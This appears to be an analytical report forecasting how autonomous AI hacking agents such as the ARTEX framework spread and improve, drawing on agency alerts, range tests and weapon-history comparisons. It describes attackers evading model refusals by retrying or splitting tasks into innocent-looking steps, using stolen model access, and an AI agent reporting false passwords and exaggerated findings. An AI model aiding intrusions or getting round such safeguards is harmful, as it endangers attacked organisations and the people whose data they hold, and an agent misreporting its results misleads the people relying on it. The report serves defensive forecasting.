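A developer called Autumn-27 released ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026, according to the FBI's alert of 13 November, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), though Greig gives the month as August. The Wall Street Journal has identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer. An ARTEX user types a goal in ordinary language, and several agents divide the work.

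Attackers were using ARTEX by August. The developer withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, saying it was meant for learning, research and authorised testing. YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026) cites a Canadian government figure that people had copied it more than 12,000 times by then. Modified versions and a commercial edition, ARTEX PRO, remained available.

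ARTEX kept spreading after its developer withdrew it. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the public internet at some point between 1 June and 24 November. About 90 per cent of them first appeared after the withdrawal. The number of panels is not the number of attackers, because security researchers also run ARTEX and one operator who moves between servers could appear several times. The FBI's alert gives a count of just over 1,600 visible panels in early November, though the FBI expects the true number of installations to be much higher because many are on private networks.

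The Liberator's designers lost control of their files in the same way, but more than 100,000 downloads in two days led to very little known use. ARTEX had perhaps an eighth as many copies after ten weeks, and attackers had already used it on several continents. Someone who downloads a gun design still has to build the gun, whereas ARTEX is most of a working tool and needs only a model to run it.

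The AI model that an agent runs on could have been a controlled input, but so far the control has been weak. ARTEX works with Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, but the attackers whose systems investigators examined mostly used cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The FBI notes that these models showed no visible safeguards when a user described the work as security testing. Greig reports that Amazon also found groups that used ARTEX to steal other people's access to AI models, then used the stolen access to search for more. Closing a group's own account does little to stop it if it is already using someone else's.

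### Fast break-ins and mostly failed attempts

The FBI says some intruders using ARTEX gained administrator-level access to an organisation less than three hours after first targeting it. This figure describes the fastest cases and does not measure how often attacks succeed.

The best count comes from the security company CrowdStrike, which investigated an October campaign by a China-based group it calls Vapor Panda. According to The Hacker News, the group targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents, and planted malicious software at nine. If the group made a serious attempt on every target, its success rate was less than 5 per cent, far below the 50 per cent needed for the repeatable stage.

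A low success rate matters less when attempts are cheap. At €2 per attempt, which the Dutch cyber agency paid in a laboratory test, 200 attempts with nine successes would cost €400, or about €44 per success. Attacking real targets would cost more, and the attackers would also have to pay for servers and staff. But even at a hundred times the price, each success would cost about €4,400.

Harm is often smaller or less certain than the headline number. In a series of attacks on South Korean financial institutions, criminals took personal information on about 67,000 people. In another case, the FBI says the compromise of ConnectWise, which supplies IT management software, "enabled access" to more than 2,250 of its customers' cloud systems. The Hacker News reports Microsoft as saying that the attackers' agents attempted to sign in to that many systems. Because Microsoft investigated the case,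 it's safer to treat the 2,250 as attempts, an unknown number of which succeeded.

The European Commission detected a cyberattack on 22 October. It reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests and other staff services for more than ten days, although the Commission had taken some services offline as a precaution. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly and knew of no ransom demand. The Commission confirmed that the attackers had used a public AI tool but didn't name it. Politico identified it as ARTEX.

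The most detailed timeline comes from the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a mostly volunteer group that warns organisations about security holes. An intruder, probably using ARTEX, broke in on the evening of 21 September. The activity was noisy enough to trigger an alarm in DIVD's monitoring software about 15 minutes later. No volunteer was watching at that hour, and nobody looked at the alarm for another seven hours and 21 minutes. DIVD didn't contain the intruder until late the following evening.

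### The Dutch laboratory test

The Netherlands' National Cyber Security Centre published its own test of ARTEX on 27 November. YAC News reports that the tool took over a server running GitLab, a program for storing source code, in about 35 minutes, using about €2 of AI processing. It defaced a deliberately insecure training website in about a minute for less than €0.20. The researchers had connected ARTEX to a version of the Chinese model GLM 5.3 with its safety restrictions removed.

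The GitLab result is real progress, but the conditions were favourable. The server ran a two-month-old version with publicly known weaknesses. ARTEX struggled to identify that version, and the 35 minutes include only the time after the version number was known. The agency tested one release of the tool with one model on two targets, and it described results in real attacks as mixed. The agency's €2 figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of what an easy break-in costs an attacker who already knows what software the victim runs.

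The test is also useful for the maturity scale because it is a reproduction. The Dutch researchers got ARTEX working without needing the developer's help. But they are professionals, like the police who test-fired the Liberator, so their result shows little about what a beginner could do. The FBI says that attackers with minimal expertise have run complex operations with ARTEX, but it does not say how many such attackers there are.

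### The rise in autumn 2026

Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in attacks with frameworks of this kind since September, with organisations in several sectors reporting incidents. The agency says these attacks are cheap largely because attackers can combine free frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

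The agency also found that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and that their tools could do nothing a typical attacker couldn't already do by other means. It still describes the frameworks as an uplift in capability, which is consistent with these findings if most of the uplift is in volume and speed. An agent can check every system on a network, including one that someone left unsecured years ago. The agency thinks ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

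The DIVD case is a partial exception because the intruder used two previously unknown flaws in the group's helpdesk software. It isn't clear whether the agent found them or its operator already had them. This matters for forecasting because an agent that regularly finds new flaws would threaten even organisations that keep their software up to date.

The agency also said the frameworks were noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warned that developers might try harder to hide future ones. Developers have little reason to make a tool quieter while the noisy version still finds plenty of victims.

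ARTEX is the best known of several such frameworks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) names it alongside Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI. The British list of rivals also includes Cairn and PentAGI, and adds RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon. Beyond these eight there must be many more that no agency has mentioned, so attackers who lose access to ARTEX can switch to another framework. As with gun designs, the most famous example is a poor guide to whether the next tool to appear on a forum will succeed.

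Few agencies have published numbers. CISA says only that it has responded to "numerous" incidents in the United States, and it doesn't separate attempts from successful break-ins. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of the bureau's latest warning, reports that Switzerland has confirmed five attacks involving AI agents. The Dutch agency says attackers use such tools in most current incidents, according to YAC News, which gives no figures.

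The largest recorded increase is in Japan. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate was about eight times as high. Many of these breaches may have involved AI, but the reports don't establish how many. Attacks on Japanese financial institutions had become a national scandal, which may have made other companies check their systems and report what they found. A single breach at a shared supplier can also produce reports from many customers.

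On 5 December the FBI extended its warning from ARTEX to the whole class of tools. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes a shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks" and reports that campaigns since at least October have targeted government and law enforcement, among other sectors. A presidential order directs US agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). The warning names no victims or suspects and announces no arrests. The Hacker News reports that in the campaigns documented so far, people still chose the targets and supervised the agents.

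### The projects on the maturity scale

| Project | Date | Who directed it | What people did | Result | Known failures | Highest stage with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosGPT | April 2023 | One anonymous person | Set the goals | Web searches and Twitter posts | Made no progress towards any goal | None |
| Extortion with Claude Code | Disclosed August 2025 | One criminal | Directed the operation | Data theft from at least 17 organisations | No count | Field use |
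| Espionage with Claude | Disclosed November 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored group | 10 to 20 per cent of the work, and the main decisions | A handful of break-ins among about 30 targets | False passwords and exaggerated findings | Field use |
| FortiGate campaign | January to February 2026 | Russian-speaking criminals | Ran much of the campaign with AI-written tools | More than 600 firewalls | Repeated failures against defended networks | Field use |
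| JadePuffer | June 2026 | Unknown attacker | Chose the victim, set up servers and probably supplied a password | One company's data destroyed | Lost key and doubtful payment address | Field use |
| ARTEX | From July 2026 | Criminals and state-backed groups | Choose targets and supervise | Break-ins in many countries | At most about 5 per cent success in one large campaign | Routine use |

The repeatable stage is blank for every project because nobody has published a count that would show a project had reached it. Only ARTEX has clear evidence of use by strangers, who were using it by August, within weeks of its release. The first known strangers to use it were attackers, so it also reached field use by August. The FGC-9 took at least nine months, and possibly more than three years, to get from release to field use.

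ARTEX probably reached routine use, with incidents from three unconnected groups, in October. It certainly seems to have done so by 13 November, about four months after its release. The exact date is uncertain because each security company uses its own names for attackers. Microsoft attributes the ConnectWise attack to a China-aligned group it calls Storm-0940, which might overlap with CrowdStrike's Vapor Panda. Even if those two are the same, the financially motivated attackers in South Korea and the several separate groups that Amazon found remain.

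Four months is also too short an estimate of ARTEX's development time. Its users benefited from years of work on language models and from earlier frameworks such as HexStrike, which attackers had adopted by September 2025. The Urutau's designers similarly benefited from the FGC-9. A forecaster who counts from ARTEX's release is measuring how fast a finished tool spreads rather than how long it takes to develop.

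Fitting a progress curve to the dates in the table would be a mistake, because they belong to unrelated attackers who differ in skill, aims and methods, and the table includes only cases that somebody thought worth publicising. The 28-month gap between April 2023 and August 2025 would dominate any fit, although criminals were surely experimenting with agents during that time.

### Missing attacks and interested witnesses

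Most of the people who report these attacks have something to sell. Sysdig, Amazon, Microsoft and CrowdStrike all sell security services and benefit when companies worry about agentic ransomware. Expel, whose analyst played down the JadePuffer case, sells them too, and tells customers to concentrate on the basics. The details in their reports are more reliable than the headlines. For example, Clark's report includes the lost key and the doubtful payment address, which both weaken its claim that ransomware no longer needs skilled people.

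AI developers see only what happens on their own models. Anthropic could describe the two campaigns of 2025 because the attackers used Claude, but it would not have seen an attack that used another company's model or an open-weight one. A model developer reported the 2025 cases in the table, while security companies and governments reported most of the 2026 cases. Some of the apparent change between the two years is therefore due to this difference in sources.

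Victims may also stay silent for weeks. The European Commission took 28 days to publicly confirm that it had been attacked, and did so only after a press report. NCTV's *Cybersecuritybeeld Nederland 2026* (2026), a Dutch government assessment, says that some cyberattacks on Dutch organisations remain invisible. Incident counts for the latest month will therefore usually be too low, as are recent counts of far-right gun cases.

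Investigators also find careless attackers more easily than careful ones. ARTEX often leaves its own name in files and network traffic, and the DIVD intruder created an account called artex.ops. Attackers who change those defaults are much harder to link to the tool. An attacker who has never used ARTEX could also put its name in a file to mislead investigators.

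## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Amateur weapon builders and makers of malicious agents both copy designs freely, and both face defenders who adapt. The largest difference is that a gun or rocket seldom improves unless somebody works on it, while an agent project can improve overnight when an AI company releases a stronger model. The history of amateur weapons is therefore a better guide to how agent projects spread than to how quickly they improve.

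### Better models from outside

Weapon builders had outside help too. Hobbyists got cheaper printers, Hamas got Iranian rockets, and Islamic State bought drones that a beginner could fly. But the help came irregularly and usually improved only one part of the weapon. A better printer made a stronger Liberator pistol, but it still fired a single shot. Because a better model can improve nearly every step an agent takes, it can make even an abandoned agent framework dangerous. Abandoned gun designs have no real equivalent to this.

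The research group METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then gives AI models the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold a year. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. This is the time a person would need, and the model usually finishes much sooner.

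The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a plausible error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could become anything from 12 to 62. METR (2026) had warned in March that its estimates were often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, partly because it had only about 230 tasks.

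Multiplying task length by ten doesn't always make tasks harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. Some of the early growth in time horizons was less impressive than it looked, but today's models are far beyond that range.

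Time horizons are longest on tasks whose answers a computer can check, which is a more serious problem for forecasting attacks. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google measured in their own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

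METR's trend is probably a fair guide to how quickly AI agents improve at the technical steps of a break-in, but it would overstate their progress at choosing victims and collecting the money, where mistakes like JadePuffer's lost key become apparent only later.

### A test network with no planted way in

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures hacking ability more directly. It builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, that a model has to break into by itself. One earlier range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and takes a human professional about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. The next-best model averaged 16.

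AISI had deliberately left a weak route through that network. It planted none in Zero Energy, its hardest range, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research and follows many standard defensive practices. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results for three OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the median cost of a success at $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

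Long attacks exaggerate small differences in ability, so a change from no successes to nothing but successes can reflect a smaller improvement than it suggests. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and one error ends it. An agent with a 90 per cent chance of success at each step completes the attack about 3 per cent of the time, while one with a 99 per cent chance completes it more than 70 per cent of the time. Agents can often retry, which reduces the effect. Still, the security company Irregular found much smaller differences on short tests of single skills. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success at attacking simulated networks rose from 94 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, and success at finding and exploiting weaknesses rose from 85 to 100 per cent. A malicious project could therefore show no progress through several generations of models and then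 start working with the next one.

The range result also leaves out much of what a real attacker faces:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to public users.
- No security team watched the network or responded, so the test says nothing about avoiding detection or staying inside. Irregular did test evasion, where GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent and its predecessor 51.
- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. This gave the models fewer ways in, but also less to search through.
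- A configuration mistake gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended, although they had no passwords. The next version will test breaking in and moving around inside separately.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. It warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. But the NCSC thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that fall short of its basic security standards.

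The test may also understate what the models can do. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time it was used.

### Splitting progress between model, framework and operator

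When an agent project improves, the cause may be a better model, a better framework or a more skilled operator. A tester can separate these causes by changing one and holding the other two fixed. The equivalent for guns would be to print the 2013 Liberator file on a 2013 printer and then on a 2024 printer.

Suppose a tester has an old and a new version of both the model and the framework behind Magpie, the hypothetical AI agent that steals databases, and can recruit novices and experts to run it. Every run uses unfamiliar practice servers and the same spending limit. The success rates below are invented.

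| Model | Framework | Operator | Success rate (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Novice | 10% |
| New | Old | Novice | 30% |
| Old | New | Novice | 15% |
| Old | Old | Expert | 20% |
| Old | New | Expert | 30% |
| New | New | Expert | 70% |

Relative to the first row, the new model alone adds 20 percentage points, the new framework 5 and the expert 10. These add up to 35 points, but changing all three adds 60, so the other 25 come from combinations. For example, an expert may notice when the new model is pursuing a dead end and redirect it, which a novice couldn't do.

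The model's share of the credit therefore depends on the user's skill and the framework. The model adds 20 percentage points for a novice with the old framework but 40, from 30 to 70 per cent, for an expert with the new one. Reporting both figures would be more honest than picking one.

The tester also needs enough runs. With 100 per row, chance could easily produce the 5-point gain from the framework but is very unlikely to produce the 20-point gain from the model. Reliably detecting the smaller gain would take about 700 runs per row. That is affordable when a run costs a few dollars, but the comparison between operators also needs many different people, because someone who has done the task 20 times is no longer a novice.

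AISI's test of three models on one range is the closest public example of changing only the model. Even that test doesn't fully isolate the model's effect, since AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. The Dutch test of ARTEX used one model and one version of the framework, so it doesn't show how much of the result was due to ARTEX.

If most of the improvement comes from new models, calendar time will predict it better than a curve fitted to the project's own attempts.

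### What novices and experts gain

Kenney's distinction between written knowledge and practical know-how suggests that a manual alone will rarely turn a novice into a capable hacker. AI can do more than a manual because it can write code for the specific task, and an agent can also run that code and correct the errors. Che, Poveda and colleagues, in *Script Kiddie Uplift* (2026), tested the first advantage, writing code for the task, on people. A script kiddie is an attacker with little skill who relies on other people's code.

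The study used eight attack tasks that a novice could plausibly attempt, each divided into steps that experts checked for feasibility. Thirty-eight novices then made 101 attempts, using either code written by mid-2025 language models or only the internet. Those with AI-written code got 0.88 of a step further on average (95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks.

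A second analysis, which combined the results task by task, was less conclusive. It estimated a 59 per cent chance that a randomly chosen novice with AI-written code would outperform one without it, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The interval ran from 46 to 72 per cent, so the result could be due to chance. Together, the two analyses suggest a real but modest benefit.

Weaker participants seemed to gain the most. Among people who completed tasks in both settings, those below the 60th percentile closed 47 per cent of the gap to the top performers. Part of this gain may be regression to the mean, since people who do badly once tend to do better the next time even without help. The trial predates current models and tested AI-written code rather than an autonomous agent, so it probably understates what a novice can do with a tool like ARTEX.

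No comparable trial seems to have measured how much AI helps experts. They need a different kind of help, because they already know how to break in and mainly lack time. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) assumes this type of attacker, technically sophisticated but short of labour. Experts can also make better use of what a model finds. Mythos Preview identified thousands of potentially serious flaws across nearly 1,000 open-source projects, according to Open Source For You's *FBI Flags Open Source AI As Emerging Cyber Threat*. An expert could pick out the few worth exploiting, while a novice might not know where to start.

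Helping novices mostly increases the number of attacks (volume uplift). Helping experts may also put better-defended organisations at risk (target uplift), so a bank's security team would learn more from a trial with experts. The operator's skill matters less when an agent completes the whole break-in alone, as the Astra models did, though somebody still has to choose the victim and profit from the result.

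### Labour that agents save and labour that remains

The need for skilled labour limits agents less than it limited any armed group. Zhuo and colleagues argue that a shortage of skilled people used to force attackers to choose between tailoring attacks to a few valuable targets and launching generic attacks on many. An agent can tailor an attack to a small company that would not have justified a week of a skilled person's time.

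People still limit the number of attacks. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. If it saved an equal share of staff time, the same people could run five to ten times as many operations, but no more, because the remaining 10 to 20 per cent would take them as long as before. Automating more of the technical work brings less and less benefit until agents can also choose victims and handle the proceeds.

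Armed groups attacked more often as they gained recruits. But an agent operator can attack more often by spending more on computing, so shorter intervals between agent attacks may reflect only a bigger budget.

### Exact copies and cheap failures

The comparison holds best for copying. ARTEX remained available after its developer's withdrawal, much as the Liberator did after the takedown order. However, every copy of a framework is exact, while printed guns vary with the printer and the person using it.

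But attack software becomes obsolete faster than a gun design. The Liberator's file still produces the same pistol it did in 2013, whereas an attack tool stops working on systems once their owners fix the weaknesses it uses. The Dutch researchers' easy success against GitLab depended on a version two months out of date. A framework that nobody maintains should therefore become less useful, unless a new model compensates for the missing updates.

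Agent builders lose far less when an attempt fails. A failed mortar could kill its crew, and a failed 3D print wastes hours and material, but a failed agent run may cost a few dollars. This is the strongest reason to expect builders to deploy agents before they are reliable, as the IRA did with its mortars.

However, even an inexpensive attempt on a real network can set off an alarm, expose the tool to investigators or lose the attacker an account. Nor does anyone automatically learn from failures. If someone launches 1,000 copies of an agent in one afternoon, the last copy will perform no better than the first. A progress curve with b = 0.5 would count those runs as 1,000 attempts' worth of experience and wrongly predict that the next interval will be about one thirty-second of the first.

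To compare agent developers fairly with amateur weapon builders, a forecaster should count revisions, the rounds in which somebody tries the tool, examines what happened and changes something. An agent developer can probably complete many more revisions in a month than a mortar crew could, but far fewer than a thousand times as many.

### Account bans, resold access and open weights

The main controlled input for an agent operator is the model, and developers of closed models can refuse requests and close accounts. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also places stricter limits on accounts it considers higher-risk.

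An attacker who is refused can ask again. At a refusal rate of 91.5 per cent, 20 attempts would give the attacker an 83 per cent chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. Refusals therefore work best when repeated attempts lead staff to close the account. Attackers can also avoid suspicion by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking steps. Che and colleagues found that the models of mid-2025 rarely refused when a novice did this, even when the same models identified the danger in a separate test.

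Resold and stolen access weakens account bans further, although the developer can close those accounts too. People can run an open-weight model without an account, so a developer who wants to limit misuse has to act before releasing the files.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Its predecessor had scored 33 per cent, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. This fits Zhuo and colleagues' argument that filtering can't remove most hacking ability, because much of it comes from general reasoning and programming skill. They add that agents can look up missing information while they work.

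Hardware still provides some control. Moonshot puts its new Kimi model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). A model that size is far too large for an ordinary computer, so most criminals would probably rent a server or pay a company that hosts the model, and either supplier could cut them off. But there are many suppliers, so this control is weaker than the control a single developer has over its own model.

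The other protection is the lag of open-weight models, for which there are now several estimates.

| What the estimate compares | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|
| General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka) | 93 days |
| General ability, Amazon's Ergo (Raschka) | 177 days |
| Time horizons on METR's tasks (Mozilla) | About 4.4 months |
| AISI's estimate, cited by the NCSC | 4 to 6 months |
| Hacking ability (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |

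The third estimate comes from Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), which also found that horizons were doubling faster for open models than for closed ones. That would narrow the gap between them, though Mozilla made its estimate before METR's November update. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag in hacking is probably longer than 93 days, because Moonshot deliberately held that ability back.

The NCSC expects open models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027, according to KBY Technologies. Zero Energy gives a fair idea of the hacking ability that users of open models would then have, because AISI tested with safeguards off and anyone can remove the safeguards from an open model.

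The lag hardly matters for easy targets. Todd Hemmen of the FBI has said that less capable models, including open ones, can already find and exploit flaws in ways similar to Mythos. Open Source For You describes an experimental AI worm, a program that spreads by itself, that ran entirely on free models and compromised 73.8 per cent of a simulated company network. Banning attackers from the best closed models may delay attacks on a well-defended bank by several months, but it does little to protect a company with weak passwords.

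### Defenders who learn too

American troops in Iraq had to wait for armour to reach each vehicle, but a software company can offer a patch to all its customers at once. Computer defenders can therefore learn much faster than armies did, provided that customers install the patches. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC now wants organisations to update internet-facing systems within hours rather than days.

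Software makers responded quickly in 2026. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that by late September companies had issued repairs at record rates and nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. In November, however, the NCSC reported that attacks using agentic frameworks had risen markedly since September.

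Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues in the same report that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A hospital, for example, can't let an agent experiment on the systems its patients depend on, while an attacker loses little if an agent crashes a victim's server. Better models may therefore help attackers sooner than defenders, even though both can buy them.

Developers can give defenders the strongest tools first, an advantage that the armies in the weapon record lacked. OpenAI limits the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra to approved security users. Until open models catch up, these users can search their own systems for weaknesses with a tool that most attackers can't easily get. Zhuo and colleagues want to go further and have defenders build their own attacking agents, confined to audited test networks.

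Detecting an intruder helps only if somebody acts in time. The NCSC thinks attacks like those on Zero Energy would probably be detectable. But when an intruder broke into the Dutch volunteer group DIVD in September, the first alarm went unread for seven hours and 21 minutes. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run would have finished about two hours before anyone read the alarm.

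## Making a forecast and testing it against the past

A forecast is useful only if somebody can check it later. For malicious agents, a forecaster can work in five steps:

1. Fix the stage and write down what would settle the question. Nobody can check "agents will mature by 2028". People can check whether, by 31 December 2028, three unconnected groups have used open-weight agents to break into fully updated networks.
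2. Choose the reference cases before calculating anything. The weapon record contains intervals from a few months to 13 years, so someone who picks a case afterwards can support almost any date.
3. Choose a clock, which can be calendar time, the number of attempts or model releases.
4. State a range and a probability. If a forecaster gives many 80 per cent ranges, about eight in ten should contain the true answer.
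5. Run a back-test, which means going back to an earlier date, forecasting from what people knew then and comparing the result with what happened.

The choice of clock is mostly practical. Amateurs and attackers rarely count their attempts. Model releases are closer to the cause of most progress in agents, but they come irregularly and vary in importance, as the results on AISI's Zero Energy network showed. Calendar time is cruder, but weapon histories often give only dates.

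### From the Liberator to ARTEX

One milestone for both guns and agents is the release of a working design that strangers can reproduce without any part or service controlled by a single supplier. Printed guns reached it with the FGC-9, 82 months after the Liberator. A forecaster who saw the ChaosGPT video in April 2023 and expected agents to take as long as guns would have predicted an equivalent agent in February 2030.

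ARTEX was public by July 2026, after 39 months, so the forecast was 43 months too late. The FBI and *Test d’intrusion : ces frameworks agentiques détournés à des fins malveillantes* (Marchive, 2026) both give the July date.

ChaosGPT is also a generous starting point because, unlike the Liberator, it never worked. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (Fang et al., February 2024) describes a closer equivalent, an agent that broke into deliberately vulnerable practice sites. ARTEX followed 29 months later. Agents may have reached the end-point milestone before ARTEX, since attackers had adopted HexStrike, an earlier free framework, by September 2025.

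The most likely reason agents developed faster is that their developers received better models from outside, while no gun designer ever received help on that scale. Agent developers also had nothing to print or test-fire, and they didn't begin with a court case over their files. The back-test can't show how much each factor contributed, because it compares only two intervals.

For the same reason, it doesn't prove that agents develop twice as fast as guns. The gaps between successive printed guns ranged from 13 to 82 months, so an error of a factor of two is normal. Halving every interval in the gun record would still give too long a forecast for the next milestone, field use. The FGC-9 took at least nine months to get from release to field use, and half of that is at least four and a half months, but attackers were using ARTEX within about a month of its release.

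### Other starting points and two insurgent programmes

Insurgents rarely publish designs for strangers to use, so their record suits a different milestone, the first serious harm to a victim. For AI agents, that milestone is the extortion campaign carried out with Claude Code, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2025.

| Reference interval | Months | Counted from | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
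| Liberator to FGC-9 | 82 | ChaosGPT, April 2023 | February 2030 | ARTEX, July 2026 |
| Liberator to FGC-9 | 82 | Practice websites, February 2024 | December 2030 | ARTEX, July 2026 |
| Liberator to FGC-9 | 82 | Claude Code extortion, August 2025 | June 2032 | ARTEX, July 2026 |
| Hamas's first rocket to the first death in Israel | 32 | ChaosGPT, April 2023 | December 2025 | Extortion, by August 2025 |
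| Islamic State's first drone filming to its first drone killing | 26 | ChaosGPT, April 2023 | June 2025 | Extortion, by August 2025 |

The insurgent cases gave much better forecasts than the printed guns. The forecast based on Islamic State's drones was within two months of the disclosure, though the thefts themselves happened somewhat earlier. A plausible reason for the better forecasts is that Islamic State bought finished aircraft, much as agent operators rent or download finished models, so neither had to solve the hardest problem.

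But that reason is easy to find once the answer is known. The IRA took 13 years to get from its first mortar to the attack at Newry. The same interval would put an equivalent for agents in 2036, but nobody can say what the equivalent would be. Stealing files is also a much lower threshold than killing someone. The next forecast should include the drone case among its reference cases, but one close result is not enough to rely on it alone.

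A cautious forecaster in April 2023 might have combined the drone, rocket and gun intervals into a range from June 2025 to February 2030. Both the extortion campaign and ARTEX fell inside that range or close to its start. But a range of nearly five years is too wide to help a security team decide whether it has six weeks or three years to prepare.

### A forecast from model progress

The other approach ignores weapons and extrapolates from AI models. Suppose a team wants to know when unconnected groups will routinely use open-weight agents for break-ins that would take a skilled person 108 hours, or nearly three working weeks.

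The best public models now have a time horizon of up to 27 hours, so they need two more doublings. Kinniment and colleagues measured 3.6 months per doubling, so this takes 7.2 months from 20 November 2026, until late June 2027. Open-weight models are 6 to 7 months behind on hacking ability, which moves the date to January 2028. Attackers then need time to adopt the new models. ARTEX took about four months from release to routine use, and adding the same delay gives May 2028, or 17.7 months in total.

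Each row below changes one number and leaves the others alone.

| Input | Central value | Values tried | Months until routine use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 3.6 months | 2.5 to 7 months | 15.5 to 24.5 |
| Present time horizon | 27 hours | 62 to 12 hours | 13.4 to 21.9 |
| Open-weight lag | 6.5 months | 3 to 12 months | 14.2 to 23.2 |
| Adoption delay | 4 months | 1 to 12 months | 14.7 to 25.7 |
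| Time horizon needed | 108 hours | 54 to 432 hours | 14.1 to 24.9 |

Some of these limits have better support than others. The 7-month doubling time is the rate METR (2026) gives for 2019 to 2025. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* forecast that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers were spending a sizable share of their computing on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). By November it had not slowed. The 2.5-month figure is a guess at what further acceleration might look like. The 12-month adoption delay is the time between attackers' known use of HexStrike and the marked rise in attacks that the NCSC noticed in September 2026.

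The adoption delay moves the forecast date the most, by 11 months, but far less research has been done on it than on the doubling time. This ranking depends on the limits and on how far ahead the team looks. The forecast adds the doubling time once for every doubling but the adoption delay only once, so the doubling time matters more beyond about two and a half doublings.

The team partly chooses the time horizon needed, so it can keep that at 108 hours. To combine the other four inputs, the team can square the shifts in each direction, add the squares and take the square root, which assumes independent errors. The resulting range is October 2027 to May 2029. Calling this an 80 per cent range would be a judgement, because nobody has tested the limits.

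### Software tasks as a proxy for attacks

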